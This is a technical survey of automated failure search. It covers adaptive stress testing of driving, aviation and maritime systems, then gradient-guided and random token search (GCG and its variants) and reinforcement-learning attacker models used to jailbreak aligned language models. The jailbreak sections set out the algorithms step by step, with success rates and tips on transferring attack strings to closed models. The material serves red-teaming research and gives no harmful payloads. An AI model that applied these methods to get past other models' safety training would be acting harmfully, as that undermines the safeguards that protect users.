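Summing log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failing run has the highest return of all failing runs. But the rewards for failing and harmless runs must be far enough apart. Suppose R_E, the reward for a failure, is 0 and a crash requires disturbances whose log-probabilities sum to −60. In a harmless run, the log-probabilities sum to −10 and the vehicle misses a crash by 5 m, which subtracts another 5. This run's return is −15, so the search would rank it above the crash.

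The crosswalk study prevents this with a large fixed penalty:

R = 0 if the car hits a pedestrian

R = −10,000 − 1,000 · D if the run reaches its last step without a collision

R = −log(1 + M) at every other step

D is the final distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian, so a run that ends with them 2 m apart gets −12,000 and one that ends with them 10 m apart gets −20,000. M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a disturbance is. The average disturbance is zero and the six numbers are independent, so M = √Σ(xᵢ/σᵢ)², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the i-th number, xᵢ.

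The term −log(1 + M) replaces the log-likelihood and can rank failures differently. Under a normal distribution, the log-likelihood falls by M²/2, so ten steps with M = 1 lower it by 5 in total, while a single step with M = 10 lowers it by 50. With the substitute, the ten steps lower the total by 6.9 and the single step lowers it by 2.4. The substitute therefore ranks one violent swerve above a series of small deviations that is far more likely.

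Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the most likely failure sets an upper limit on how likely any other failure is. This limit holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they warn that the search can get stuck in a local optimum. They also note that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

### Monte Carlo tree search

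Monte Carlo tree search stores what it has learnt in a tree. The root is the start of the scene, each branch is a disturbance, and each node is the situation after the disturbances that lead to it. Every iteration simulates one run and has four stages:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the search follows existing branches, choosing at each node the disturbance with the highest value of Q(s, x) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, x)).
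2. Expansion: when it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node.
3. Rollout: from there it draws random disturbances until the run ends.
4. Backup: it goes back along the path and updates Q at each branch with the return that followed.

Q(s, x) is the average return after choosing x in situation s, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s, x) is the number of visits to the branch. The square-root term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried, and c sets the size of the bonus.

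For example, take a node with 20 visits and three branches, and let c be 100.

| Branch | Visits | Average return | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −40 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 6 | −55 | 71 | 16 |
| C | 2 | −90 | 122 | 32 |

The search picks C, although C has the worst average, because two visits give little information about it. If C returns −90 again, its total drops to 11 and the search picks B next.

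If a search drew a new continuous disturbance on every visit, it would practically never repeat one, so each of its averages would come from a single run. *Progressive widening* prevents this by allowing a new branch only while the node has fewer than k · N(s)^α branches. With k and α both at 0.5, the node in the example gets its fourth branch only after 36 visits.

Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which lets the tree grow much wider. After 2,000 iterations, the root has about 320 branches with an average of six visits each. Most paths therefore leave the tree after a few steps, and random rollouts fill in the rest of a 50-step run. The best run may well come from a rollout, so the algorithm separately records the best complete sequence.

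### Random seeds and the black box

The tree search needs to return to earlier situations, but many simulators don't let users read or restore their state. The aircraft collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program whose memory they couldn't read. Their solution relies on the *seed*, a number that starts a computer's pseudorandom number generator. The same seed always produces the same values.

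The search therefore chooses a seed at each step instead of a disturbance. The simulator uses the seed to draw the disturbance from its probability model, runs the step, and returns the likelihood, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred. A list of seeds such as 17, 4, 92 is enough to identify a node. To get back to it, the search resets the simulator and replays the three seeds. Each iteration simulates a run from the start anyway, so the replay adds no computation.

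Adaptive stress testing treats the system under test as a black box, but it needs more information from the simulated environment. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that the environment has to provide the likelihood of each disturbance, which may require access to the environment's internals.

Adjacent seeds, such as 17 and 18, produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't improve a promising disturbance by changing it slightly and can only draw a new one. Because one seed sets all the random numbers in a step, the search also can't keep a good movement by one pedestrian while changing the other's.

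### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In the other encounters, a failure may be impossible, or the search may have missed it.

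Tree search and random sampling had the same computing time, so the comparison includes the tree's overhead. In 100 two-aircraft encounters, tree search found more near-collisions as the time limit rose, while random sampling found none at any limit tested.

In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up with instructions to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this design problem and were working on it. Many other near-collisions happened only when a pilot manoeuvred hard towards another aircraft. The simulator left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive, so these cases are even rarer in practice than in the simulator.

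A second version of the method looks for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. It runs two simulators on the same seeds and rewards a failure in only one of them. In 2,700 encounters, it found 10 in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 22 in which only the older system, TCAS, had one. Engineers can use the same comparison to check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

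### Policy gradients

Reinforcement learning can also train a *policy*, a rule that chooses a disturbance for each state. In the crosswalk study, the policy is a neural network that takes as input the position and velocity of each pedestrian relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution. The program then draws the disturbance from that distribution.

Training alternates between simulation and adjustment. The program runs a batch of 4,000 steps with the current policy. For each disturbance it then estimates the *advantage* A(s, x), which is how much better the run turned out than the policy would normally do from that state. The network's weights θ move in the direction of

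average of A(s, x) · ∇ log π(x | s)

where π(x | s) is the density that the policy assigns to the disturbance and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Disturbances that did better than expected become more probable, and those that did worse become less so. The algorithm that Koren and colleagues used, trust region policy optimization, also limits how far the policy may change in one update, because a large step based on noisy estimates can ruin it.

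The gradient passes only through the policy, so the simulator doesn't have to be differentiable, but the policy needs the state as input. Unlike a search over seeds, the policy can adjust each of the six numbers separately and gradually, and it can apply what it learns in one state to similar states it has never visited. A *recurrent* network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can partly compensate for missing information about the state.

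### The crosswalk comparison

Koren and colleagues compared the two methods on three versions of the crosswalk. The car approaches at 25 mph and brakes only for pedestrians already on the road. The table gives the number of simulator steps each method used and the return of the collision it found. A return closer to zero means a more likely collision by the study's measure. The "one search" column divides the reported count for tree search by 100.

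| Pedestrians | Tree search, reported | Tree search, one search | Reinforcement learning | Return, tree search | Return, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 4.91 × 10⁸ | 4.91 × 10⁶ | 8 × 10⁵ | −131 | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 × 10⁶ | 1.85 × 10⁴ | 8 × 10⁵ | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two, from opposite sides | 1.61 × 10⁹ | 1.61 × 10⁷ | 1 × 10⁶ | −161 | −52 |

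The study concludes that reinforcement learning needs less than 1% of the steps that tree search needs, but its figures for the second scenario give 43%. The figures for the other two scenarios depend heavily on how the study counted steps. Koren and colleagues ran tree search 100 times, averaged the steps and multiplied the average by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. They did not multiply the counts for reinforcement learning. Without the multiplication, tree search needs about 6 times as many steps as reinforcement learning in the first scenario and 16 times as many in the third, while reinforcement learning needs 43 times as many as tree search in the second.

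The step count for tree search stops at the first collision in any rollout, while the count for reinforcement learning continues until the policy has settled on a likely collision. This makes the advantage of reinforcement learning in the first and third scenarios more convincing, since it took fewer steps despite the later stopping point. It also weakens the result for tree search in the second scenario, where a pedestrian who keeps walking gets hit, because a policy that starts near the average disturbance would presumably cause a collision early in training.

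Reinforcement learning found more likely collisions than tree search in all three comparisons. Tree search had trouble removing sensor errors that did not contribute to the collision. Even with those errors set to zero, its returns would have been −71, −15 and −104. A random draw of six numbers from the pedestrian model lowers the return by about 1.2 on average, so 100 random steps would lower it by about 120. Tree search's return of −131 in the first scenario is no better, which suggests that it had found a collision but had hardly begun to make it more likely. However, the substitute for the log-likelihood exaggerates the gap between the two methods. A disturbance with M = 0.1 lowers the return by 0.095, but it would lower the true log-likelihood by only 0.005.

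Reinforcement learning also had access to positions and velocities, which tree search did not. The comparison therefore shows only that a policy with access to the state found more probable collisions than tree search did and, in the two harder scenarios, used fewer steps. The study doesn't include random trials, so it can't show how much either method improved on them.

In two of the three scenarios, the collision was the pedestrian's fault. Only the second scenario revealed a defect in the car, which ignored people approaching from the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions the car is responsible for, much as UN Regulation No. 157 separates preventable cut-ins from unpreventable ones.

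### Flight plans and repeated failures

Moss and colleagues tested software that computes an aircraft's path from a flight plan. The search chose 12 waypoints, each with a direction, a distance, a wind direction and a wind speed. A turn counted as a failure if its stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its radius and angle. The search added waypoints one at a time but got a score only at the end, because the software requires a complete plan.

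Each method had 5,000 runs. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a sampling distribution to its best trials, much like a simpler CMA-ES.

| Method | Failures | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Random trials | 5 | 128 |
| Random routes from a navigation database | 0 | – |

Most of tree search's nearly 900-fold advantage over random trials in the first column comes from repetition. After about 500 runs, the search had found a region with failures and kept returning to it, and Moss and colleagues say that some of the failures may differ only slightly. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, a case that developers need to see only once. The study doesn't report how many distinct faults the 4,394 failures represent.

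The times to the first failure differ by a factor of two, based on one experiment per method. Random trials were also lucky to find a failure within 61 runs. At 5 failures in 5,000 runs, the first should take about 1,000 runs on average, and the chance of finding one within 61 is about 6%. So tree search probably helped, but the evidence is thin. Part of the improvement came from modifying the rollouts to insert the best action found so far halfway through.

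The study also changed the reward in a way that suits only some problems. A failing run receives 100 · (log p − d), where a more severe failure has a more negative d. If the failure is mild and the flight plan unlikely, the bracketed term is negative, and multiplying by 100 makes it a heavy penalty. The search therefore avoids mild, unlikely failures and concentrates on severe ones.

### When the reward gives no direction

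Without a miss distance, the search is rewarded only for choosing likely disturbances until it finds its first failure. In a mature system, likely disturbances are harmless, so this reward leads the search away from failures. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a *sparse reward* problem.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested the crosswalk again without the distance term. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which players must complete long sequences of actions before they score. The algorithm keeps a pool of *cells*. In the crosswalk version, each cell represents a time step and a rounded disturbance, and stores the sequence of disturbances that led there. Each run picks a cell, favouring those with a high estimated return and few visits, then replays its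 sequence and explores at random from there. Because this exploration starts from a point that an earlier run reached, the search can get far from ordinary behaviour without repeating a lucky sequence by chance.

In the easy scenario, which kept the distance term, tree search, reinforcement learning and Go-Explore all found collisions. In the medium scenario, which had no distance term and up to 50 steps, reinforcement learning found none. The hard scenario divided the same five seconds into 100 shorter steps, and only Go-Explore found collisions there. However, tree search found likelier collisions than Go-Explore in the medium scenario, as did reinforcement learning in the easy one. The budget was 100 batches of 500 steps, a sixteenth of what reinforcement learning used for one pedestrian in the earlier study, so the methods that failed might still find collisions with a larger budget.

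A known failure can be the starting point for a further search. The *backwards algorithm* resets the simulator to the last step before the collision and trains a policy from there, which is easy because the collision is one step away. It then moves the starting point back one step and trains again, until the policy covers the whole run. Koren and Kochenderfer applied it to every collision that the three methods had found, and each time it produced a more likely collision. In the easy scenario, tree search and reinforcement learning then both came close to the best possible return of zero. But the extra training used batches ten times as large as the original search, and the study doesn't show what the original methods would have achieved with the same additional budget.

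Sometimes the missing piece is the probability model. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a motorway driving policy by controlling the eight nearest vehicles. Each vehicle could change lane to either side, accelerate, brake or do nothing, which gives 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations per step. Nobody had a formula for how likely each combination was. Instead, people labelled recorded situations as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learnt to predict their labels. At each step, the search received the reward

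(1 − σ²) · β · μ + σ² · h(s)

where μ is the predicted probability of danger, σ² is the network's uncertainty, β is a weight and h(s) is a simple measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead. When the network is unsure, the reward relies more on the distance.

Du and Driggs-Campbell judged the results with a separate set of formulas for safe driving. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe moments in a failing run rose from 21% with the distance measure alone to 32%. They also tried to detect dangerous states by looking for moments when, by the driving policy's own estimates, its best action was much better than its average one. That hardly changed the results, perhaps because the estimated outcomes of all actions are equally bad once a crash is unavoidable. The study did not measure how many trials the search needed to find failing runs.

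### City streets and ships in 2026

Recent studies give more weight to plausible behaviour. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) uses tree search on streets in four accident-prone parts of Hong Kong. The search controls one vehicle's steering and acceleration in fixed increments, while the other vehicles follow ordinary driver models. The traffic simulator can save and restore its state, so the search does not need seeds.

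The reward combines collisions with penalties for harsh acceleration, sharp turns and unnatural driving. In 2,000 runs, 85% of the searches with these penalties produced a collision, compared with 75.6% without them. The average number of different collisions per run was also higher with the penalties, at 428 compared with 381. The penalties shifted the search towards hard braking, which Li and colleagues regard as closer to how real accidents happen. Their only comparison without a search was a vehicle that drove normally and never crashed. A vehicle with random steering and braking would have been a more informative baseline.

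In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of decisions needed to test a ship's collision-avoidance system. Their search controls two other ships. Setting a ship's acceleration at every step tends to produce abrupt and unrealistic movements, whereas their policy only chooses waypoints, at most five per ship, and an autopilot steers between them. Each waypoint takes an angle and a length, so a whole encounter has at most 20 numbers. CMA-ES and Bayesian optimization can also search that few numbers, although they would have to start again for each new traffic situation.

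Part of the simulator's state is hidden, so Sitorus and colleagues compared a recurrent policy with two that have no memory. They trained the policies on 100 traffic situations, then counted the situations in which each policy caused a collision with the ship under test.

| Learning algorithm | Average over five training runs | Range | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization with memory | 66.8% | 64–69% | 5.4 days |
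| Proximal policy optimization without memory | 65.2% | 58–71% | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic, without memory | 51.8% | 43–57% | 7.1 days |

Memory may have made the results more consistent, but it did not clearly make the search more effective. Although the study attributes the best average to memory, the versions with and without it differ by only 1.6 percentage points, well within the variation between training runs, and the version without memory did better in three of the five pairs.

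Training took 10 million decisions per run. At roughly six decisions per encounter, that is about 1.7 million simulated encounters, or 17,000 for each traffic situation. The study doesn't report what random waypoints would have found in the same number of encounters. It also measured the collision rates on the situations used for training, so these rates don't show how the policy would do in unfamiliar traffic.

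Training a policy would be easier to justify if engineers could reuse it on later versions of a system. Sitorus and colleagues tested this by making the ship turn to port instead of starboard to avoid other ships. The trained policy's collision rate fell from 68% to 19%. After another 10 million decisions of training on both versions, the rate was 55% on each. A policy learns the weaknesses of a particular system, so a change in that system's behaviour can make much of the training obsolete.

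## Gradient-guided search over tokens

A search over cut-ins can shorten the gap from 20 m to 19.5 m and check whether the score falls. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because tokens with adjacent numbers in a language model's vocabulary, such as 5,000 and 5,001, may have nothing in common. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on a prompt because it has to move the input a short way in the direction that lowers the score. Gradient-guided search uses the gradient only to guess which tokens might lower the score, then tests those tokens in the prompt.

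This section again uses the harmless example of finding 20 tokens that make a small open model print a fixed quotation, here 30 tokens long.

### The loss and the estimate for a swap

The score is again the negative log-likelihood, here written out token by token for the prompt x and the quotation y:

L(x) = −Σ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

The program feeds the model the prompt and the whole quotation together, so one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) gives all 30 probabilities.

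Suppose the first five tokens of the quotation have a probability of 0.001 each, and the other 25 have 0.95 each because the model can predict the rest from the opening. The first five then contribute 34.5 to the loss and the other 25 only 1.3, so almost all of the search goes into raising the probability of those first five.

The first thing a model does with a token is look up its *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. A lookup has no gradient. But *ADAPT* (2026), a study of how to find text that strongly activates one part of a model, explains that the lookup gives the same result as multiplying the embedding table by a *one-hot vector*, which has a 1 at the token's number and 0 everywhere else. Multiplication does have a gradient. If the token at position i is u, the estimated loss after swapping it for v is

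L(x with v at i) ≈ L(x) + gᵢ(v) − gᵢ(u), where gᵢ(v) = w_v · ∇ᵢL

Here w_v is the embedding of v, and ∇ᵢL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. A backward pass, which works back through the network from the loss to the input, computes ∇ᵢL for all positions at once. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one forward and one backward pass give 640,000 values of g, enough to estimate the effect of every single-token swap.

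### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate to fool a program that sorted news articles by topic. The researchers used it to choose single-character swaps, keeping the ten most promising versions of the text at each step. After the swaps, the program misclassified more than 90% of the articles with at least 90% confidence.

*AutoPrompt* (2020) applied the estimate to prompts for language models, but used it only to shortlist token swaps. It takes the k tokens with the best estimates at one position, runs the model on each resulting prompt and keeps the one that does best.

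*Greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG) is the version that most later work builds on. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one change to AutoPrompt, spreading the candidates over all positions instead of picking one position in advance. They tested the methods on a task much like the quotation example. A 20-token prompt had to make a model print an exact string, but here the string was one that the model's developers had trained it to avoid.

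| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| PEZ and GBDA (continuous relaxations) | 0% | 0% |

GCG and AutoPrompt evaluated the same number of candidates per step, so GCG's gain over AutoPrompt comes from how it chooses which token positions to change. The target strings averaged 16 tokens, so most of them would fit in a 20-token prompt, which makes the task easier than eliciting a 30-token quotation.

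### One step of GCG

The search starts from any 20 tokens and repeats five operations:

1. **Gradient.** Run one forward and one backward pass to get gᵢ(v) for every position and token.
2. **Shortlist.** At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the lowest gᵢ(v). This leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. **Batch.** Draw 512 swaps at random, each by picking a position and then a token from its shortlist.
4. **Evaluation.** Run the model on each of the 512 new prompts and compute the true loss.
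5. **Update.** Continue from the prompt with the lowest loss.

In the published algorithm, the fifth operation doesn't compare the winning candidate with the old prompt, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

Here are three swaps at one position with invented numbers. The current token has a gradient value of 0.4.

| New token | gᵢ(v) | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
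| A | −2.6 | −3.0 | +1.2 |
| B | −1.4 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.6 |

A search that relied on the estimate alone would choose A and make the prompt worse. GCG chooses C if C is on the shortlist and in the batch.

A batch of 512 tests 0.08% of the 639,980 possible single swaps. The default run of 500 steps uses 256,000 forward passes for evaluation and 500 backward passes. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 8.9 seconds per step for exact strings on Llama-2-7B with one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, a full run takes about 74 minutes. Testing every swap would take about three hours per step and 64 days per run.

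### How far the gradient can be trusted

The gradient is accurate only for tiny changes to an embedding, but swapping a token means jumping to a different embedding, and the loss can curve in any way between the two. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a related flaw in GCG's ranking. The estimated change in loss is the product of the jump's length, the gradient's length and the cosine of the angle between them. A jump of length 4 with a cosine of −0.2 therefore ranks above a jump of length 1 with a cosine of −0.7, even though the longer jump is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The linear estimate is also least reliable for long jumps.

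The most direct test of whether the gradient helps is in *May I have your Attention?* (2025), where Pandya, Labunets and colleagues compared GCG with a version that draws its candidates from random swaps. They ran both on 50 examples with a single-word target, using GCG's usual 500 steps and 512 candidates, and computed each candidate's exact loss. As they averaged more runs per example, the mean difference in the best loss went from 0.7 in favour of random swaps to 0.2 in favour of the gradient, and the standard deviation across examples fell from 8.4 to 2.5. With 50 examples, the last result has a margin of error of about 0.7, so the gradient's advantage was probably below 0.9, which corresponds to making the target word at most 2.5 times as likely.

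However, Pandya and colleagues used a setting designed to test defences against instructions hidden in documents, and they wanted to explain why GCG almost never breaks one of these defences. The gradient may be more useful on an ordinary model. In the original HotFlip tests, gradient-guided changes did far more damage than random ones, but the target was a small classifier that read characters rather than tokens.

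Another way to test the gradient is to make it less accurate. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skipped the backward pass and predicted the gradient from the model's internal state with a linear formula. On the test set HarmBench, GCG's success rate was 49.4% with the exact gradient and 50.9% with the predicted one on Qwen2.5-3B, 17.2% and 19.4% on Llama-2-7B, and 5.0% and 4.4% on Qwen3-4B. These differences are all within the margin of error. The faster version processed 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second and, wherever GCG succeeded at all, had 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second.

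Either the prediction is good or the quality of the proposals hardly matters, and the study doesn't show which. Its random baseline was a single random string per prompt, with no search. The informative control would have been random proposals with exact evaluation. The speedup also depends on the set-up. With GCG's default settings, the backward pass is less than 1% of the computation, so removing it would save almost nothing. Ciosek and colleagues ran much shorter searches, taking roughly ten seconds per prompt or less. The formula also needs new training data for each model and type of prompt.

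Zhao and colleagues' method, *probe sampling*, saves time on the exact evaluations instead. A much smaller draft model, GPT-2, computes the loss of all 512 candidates, and the target model computes it for a small random sample of them. The agreement between the two models' rankings of this sample is scored as α, from 0 to 1. The target model then evaluates only the draft model's best (1 − α) · 512/R candidates, which is 32 when R = 8 and α = 0.5. By the study's formula, two unrelated rankings have an α of 0.5 on average, so the method skips most evaluations even when the draft model's ranking is uninformative.

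On Llama-2, probe sampling made each step 3.5 times faster and raised the success rate from 69% to 81%. Combined with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse prompt, it was 5.6 times faster and had a 74% success rate. In these tests, any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. When the model instead had to produce an exact string, probe sampling alone raised the success rate from 57% to 69%. Choosing less carefully among the shortlisted swaps therefore didn't lower the success rate and may have raised it.

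The best evidence that the gradient does carry information comes from studying which positions to change. GCG picks positions at random, but *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning swap usually replaced a token whose value gᵢ(u) was positive. The formula for the estimated loss predicts this, because it subtracts gᵢ(u). GCG leaves that term out because it is the same for every candidate at a given position. Li and colleagues restricted the search to positions with a positive value and changed several of them at once. On Llama-2, the success rate on 50 test requests rose from 54% to 74%, and the search was up to 1.5 times faster. They made both changes together, so part of the gain may come from the multiple swaps.

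Gains of this size call for some caution because results for the baseline, GCG, vary between papers. For single requests on Llama-2, Zou and colleagues reported a GCG success rate of 56%, Zhao's group 69% and Li's group 54%. These studies used different test sets, run lengths and ways of counting success.

### Local minima

GCG changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves. In the quotation example, two tokens might help only as a pair, such as the two halves of the author's name. If each half raises the loss on its own, a greedy search has little chance of reaching the pair. Testing all double swaps is impractical because 20 positions allow about 195 billion of them.

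A common remedy is to make the search less greedy. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces both of GCG's greedy choices with sampling. A token enters the shortlist with probability proportional to exp(−gᵢ(v)/T₁), and a candidate becomes the next prompt with probability proportional to exp(−Δ/T₂), where Δ is the difference between its loss and the lowest loss in the batch. The temperatures T₁ and T₂ control how often the search picks something other than the best option.

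On Llama-3.2-1B, the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the share that GPT-4o judged harmful stayed at about 40%. A higher T₂ made both results worse. Relaxing the gradient ranking had little effect, which fits the view that the exact ranking matters little. However, T₁, which controls this relaxation, fell by 4% per step and was below 2% of its starting value after 100 steps, so the sampling may have been almost as strict as in ordinary GCG for most of the run.

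Tan and colleagues also found that ordinary GCG did worse on larger models. It succeeded, as judged by GPT-4o, in 62.6% of cases on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on one with 1 billion and 4.0% on one with 20 billion. They suggest that larger models have a more complicated loss with more places where the search can get stuck. But the three models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. Each run also had only 20,000 evaluations, 8% of GCG's default, so a longer search might do better on the largest model.

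### Searching between the tokens

*Continuous relaxations* replace each token with a weighted mixture of tokens, or with a freely chosen embedding, so that most of the search can use ordinary gradient descent. At the end, they round each position to an actual token.

Rounding is the weak point of this method. Suppose the search settles on a mixture of 60% of one token and 40% of another at some position, with a loss of 0.5. Text can't contain such a mixture, and rounding to the first token might raise the loss to 6. The errors add up when rounding 20 positions at once.

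In the 2023 comparison, the relaxations PEZ and GBDA didn't produce a single exact string. On Vicuna, their average losses were 2.3 and 2.9, compared with 0.1 for GCG. But the relaxations used roughly a tenth of GCG's computation. Each ran 16 prompts for 500 steps, or 8,000 forward and backward passes, and a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

More recent results instead favor relaxation. In *Claudini* (2026), a benchmark of more than 30 token-search methods, the strongest optimizers for harmless random targets build on ADC, a relaxation that gradually pushes each mixture towards a single token. This avoids one big rounding step at the end and uses the gradient for small movements, where it is accurate, rather than for jumps between tokens.

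### Random search without gradients

If random proposals do nearly as well as GCG's, a search may not need gradients. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) tests a very simple gradient-free search. The search starts with 100 copies of one punctuation mark and goes through the positions in order. At each position, it tries five random tokens and keeps the best one if it lowers the loss. The budget of 100,000 evaluations allows about 1,000 tries per position, equal to about 3% of a 32,000-token vocabulary.

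The targets were the openings of 50 replies that a safe model should not give. The prompt contained only the 100 tokens, so it never mentioned the subject of the reply.

| Model | Success rate | Average evaluations per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 62% | 33,536 |
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 |

These searches needed far fewer evaluations than the 256,000 in a full GCG run, but the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. These searches used prompts five times as long, which gives them more freedom. A run also counted as a success if a judge gave full marks to the best reply from any point in the run, so the judge probably overrated some of the successful replies. Rando and Vaiter didn't run GCG in the same set-up, but they found that their task takes many more evaluations than a similar random search needed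 in earlier work, where it started from a carefully written prompt.

Random search requires only the probabilities of the target text, not the model's weights, so it also works on closed models whose interfaces return those probabilities.

The strings it finds are easy to detect. The tested models give them a far lower probability than natural text of the same length, so a filter that measures this probability could catch them.

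### The choice of target text

All of these searches minimise the loss of one specific text. For the quotation, producing that text is the whole goal, but the loss can still be misleading. It may be high when the model writes "Here is the quotation" and then prints it perfectly, because the loss measures the probability that the reply *begins* with the quotation.

When the goal is a type of behaviour, the researcher has to guess how a failing reply would begin. Zou and colleagues targeted an opening that agrees to the request and repeats its subject. They advise against targeting only the first word, because a prompt can produce an agreeable first word by changing the subject. A model can also produce the target opening and then refuse to continue, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a failure. The search also ignores any failure that starts with different words.

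The looser goal also makes differences between methods harder to see. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 88% of the time on exact strings and AutoPrompt 25%, but the rates were 99% and 95% when any reply that attempted the requested behaviour counted. The fixed quotation is therefore a better test of the search itself.

The position of the searched tokens also affects the success rate. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG with the tokens either before or after a fixed request. Placing them before the request raised success from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 94% to 71% on Mistral-7B. Searching only one position can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

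### From open models to closed ones

To test a closed model with GCG, researchers run the search on open surrogate models and then try the resulting string on the closed one. Zou's group made the strings more general by summing the losses over 25 requests and several open models, so that one string had to work for all of them. They then tested the strings on 388 new requests.

| Closed model | Request alone | Best single search | Any of several strings |
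|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as a success if at least one of four strings worked, so it measures how often a tester who tries all four would succeed, not how reliable any one string is. Zou's group point out that Vicuna, one of the surrogates, was trained on ChatGPT's replies and may share some of its weaknesses, which could explain the high rates for OpenAI's models.

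Transfer was much weaker when Li's group repeated the test a year later, in 2024. GCG strings worked in 10% to 12% of cases on GPT-3.5, 4% to 10% on GPT-4, and 0% to 3% on the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3. The lower rates on the older models could be due to changes in those models or to a stricter check, since Li's group also reviewed the replies by hand. All of these models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

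Transfer is unreliable even between open models of similar size. Eddoubi and colleagues tested strings from each of five models on the other four and counted a success if the string worked when placed either before or after the request. Success rates ranged from 0% to 73%, and the receiving model mattered more than the source. Depending on the source, strings from other models worked in 52% to 73% of cases on Vicuna but in at most 1% on Llama-2. Yet a search on Llama-2 itself succeeded in about 40% of cases, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that a closed model is safe.

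A longer search on the surrogate can make transfer worse. In one of the 2023 runs, success on closed models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then fell, while the loss on the surrogates kept improving slightly. The later steps apparently fitted the string to peculiarities of the surrogates. For a closed model, it is therefore better to test several prompts saved throughout the run than to rely on the one with the lowest loss.

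## Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning

GCG must repeat its search for each new target text, and it usually produces a string that no person would write. An attacker model can instead learn to write prompts for a given goal. A judge scores the target model's reply to each prompt, and training then adjusts the attacker's weights so that high-scoring prompts become more likely. The method is black-box because it needs only the target model's text output. Training takes a lot of compute, but one trained attacker can write prompts for many goals.

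Perez and colleagues introduced this set-up in 2022, using a toxic-text classifier as the judge. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues found that attackers trained this way keep repeating a few successful prompts. Success rates have risen a great deal since then, but repetition remains the method's main weakness.

### Reward and drift

The reward r rises as a reply gets closer to failure. Training maximises

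E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x) is the average reward for the prompt x, π is the attacker and π₀ is the same model before training. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over the attacker's prompts. It penalises drift from the original model, which keeps the prompts readable. Written out, the penalty gives each prompt a bonus of β · log π₀(x), much like the log-likelihood in the reward for adaptive stress testing, a likeness on which the method ASTPrompter builds.

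Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the best possible attacker for this objective:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

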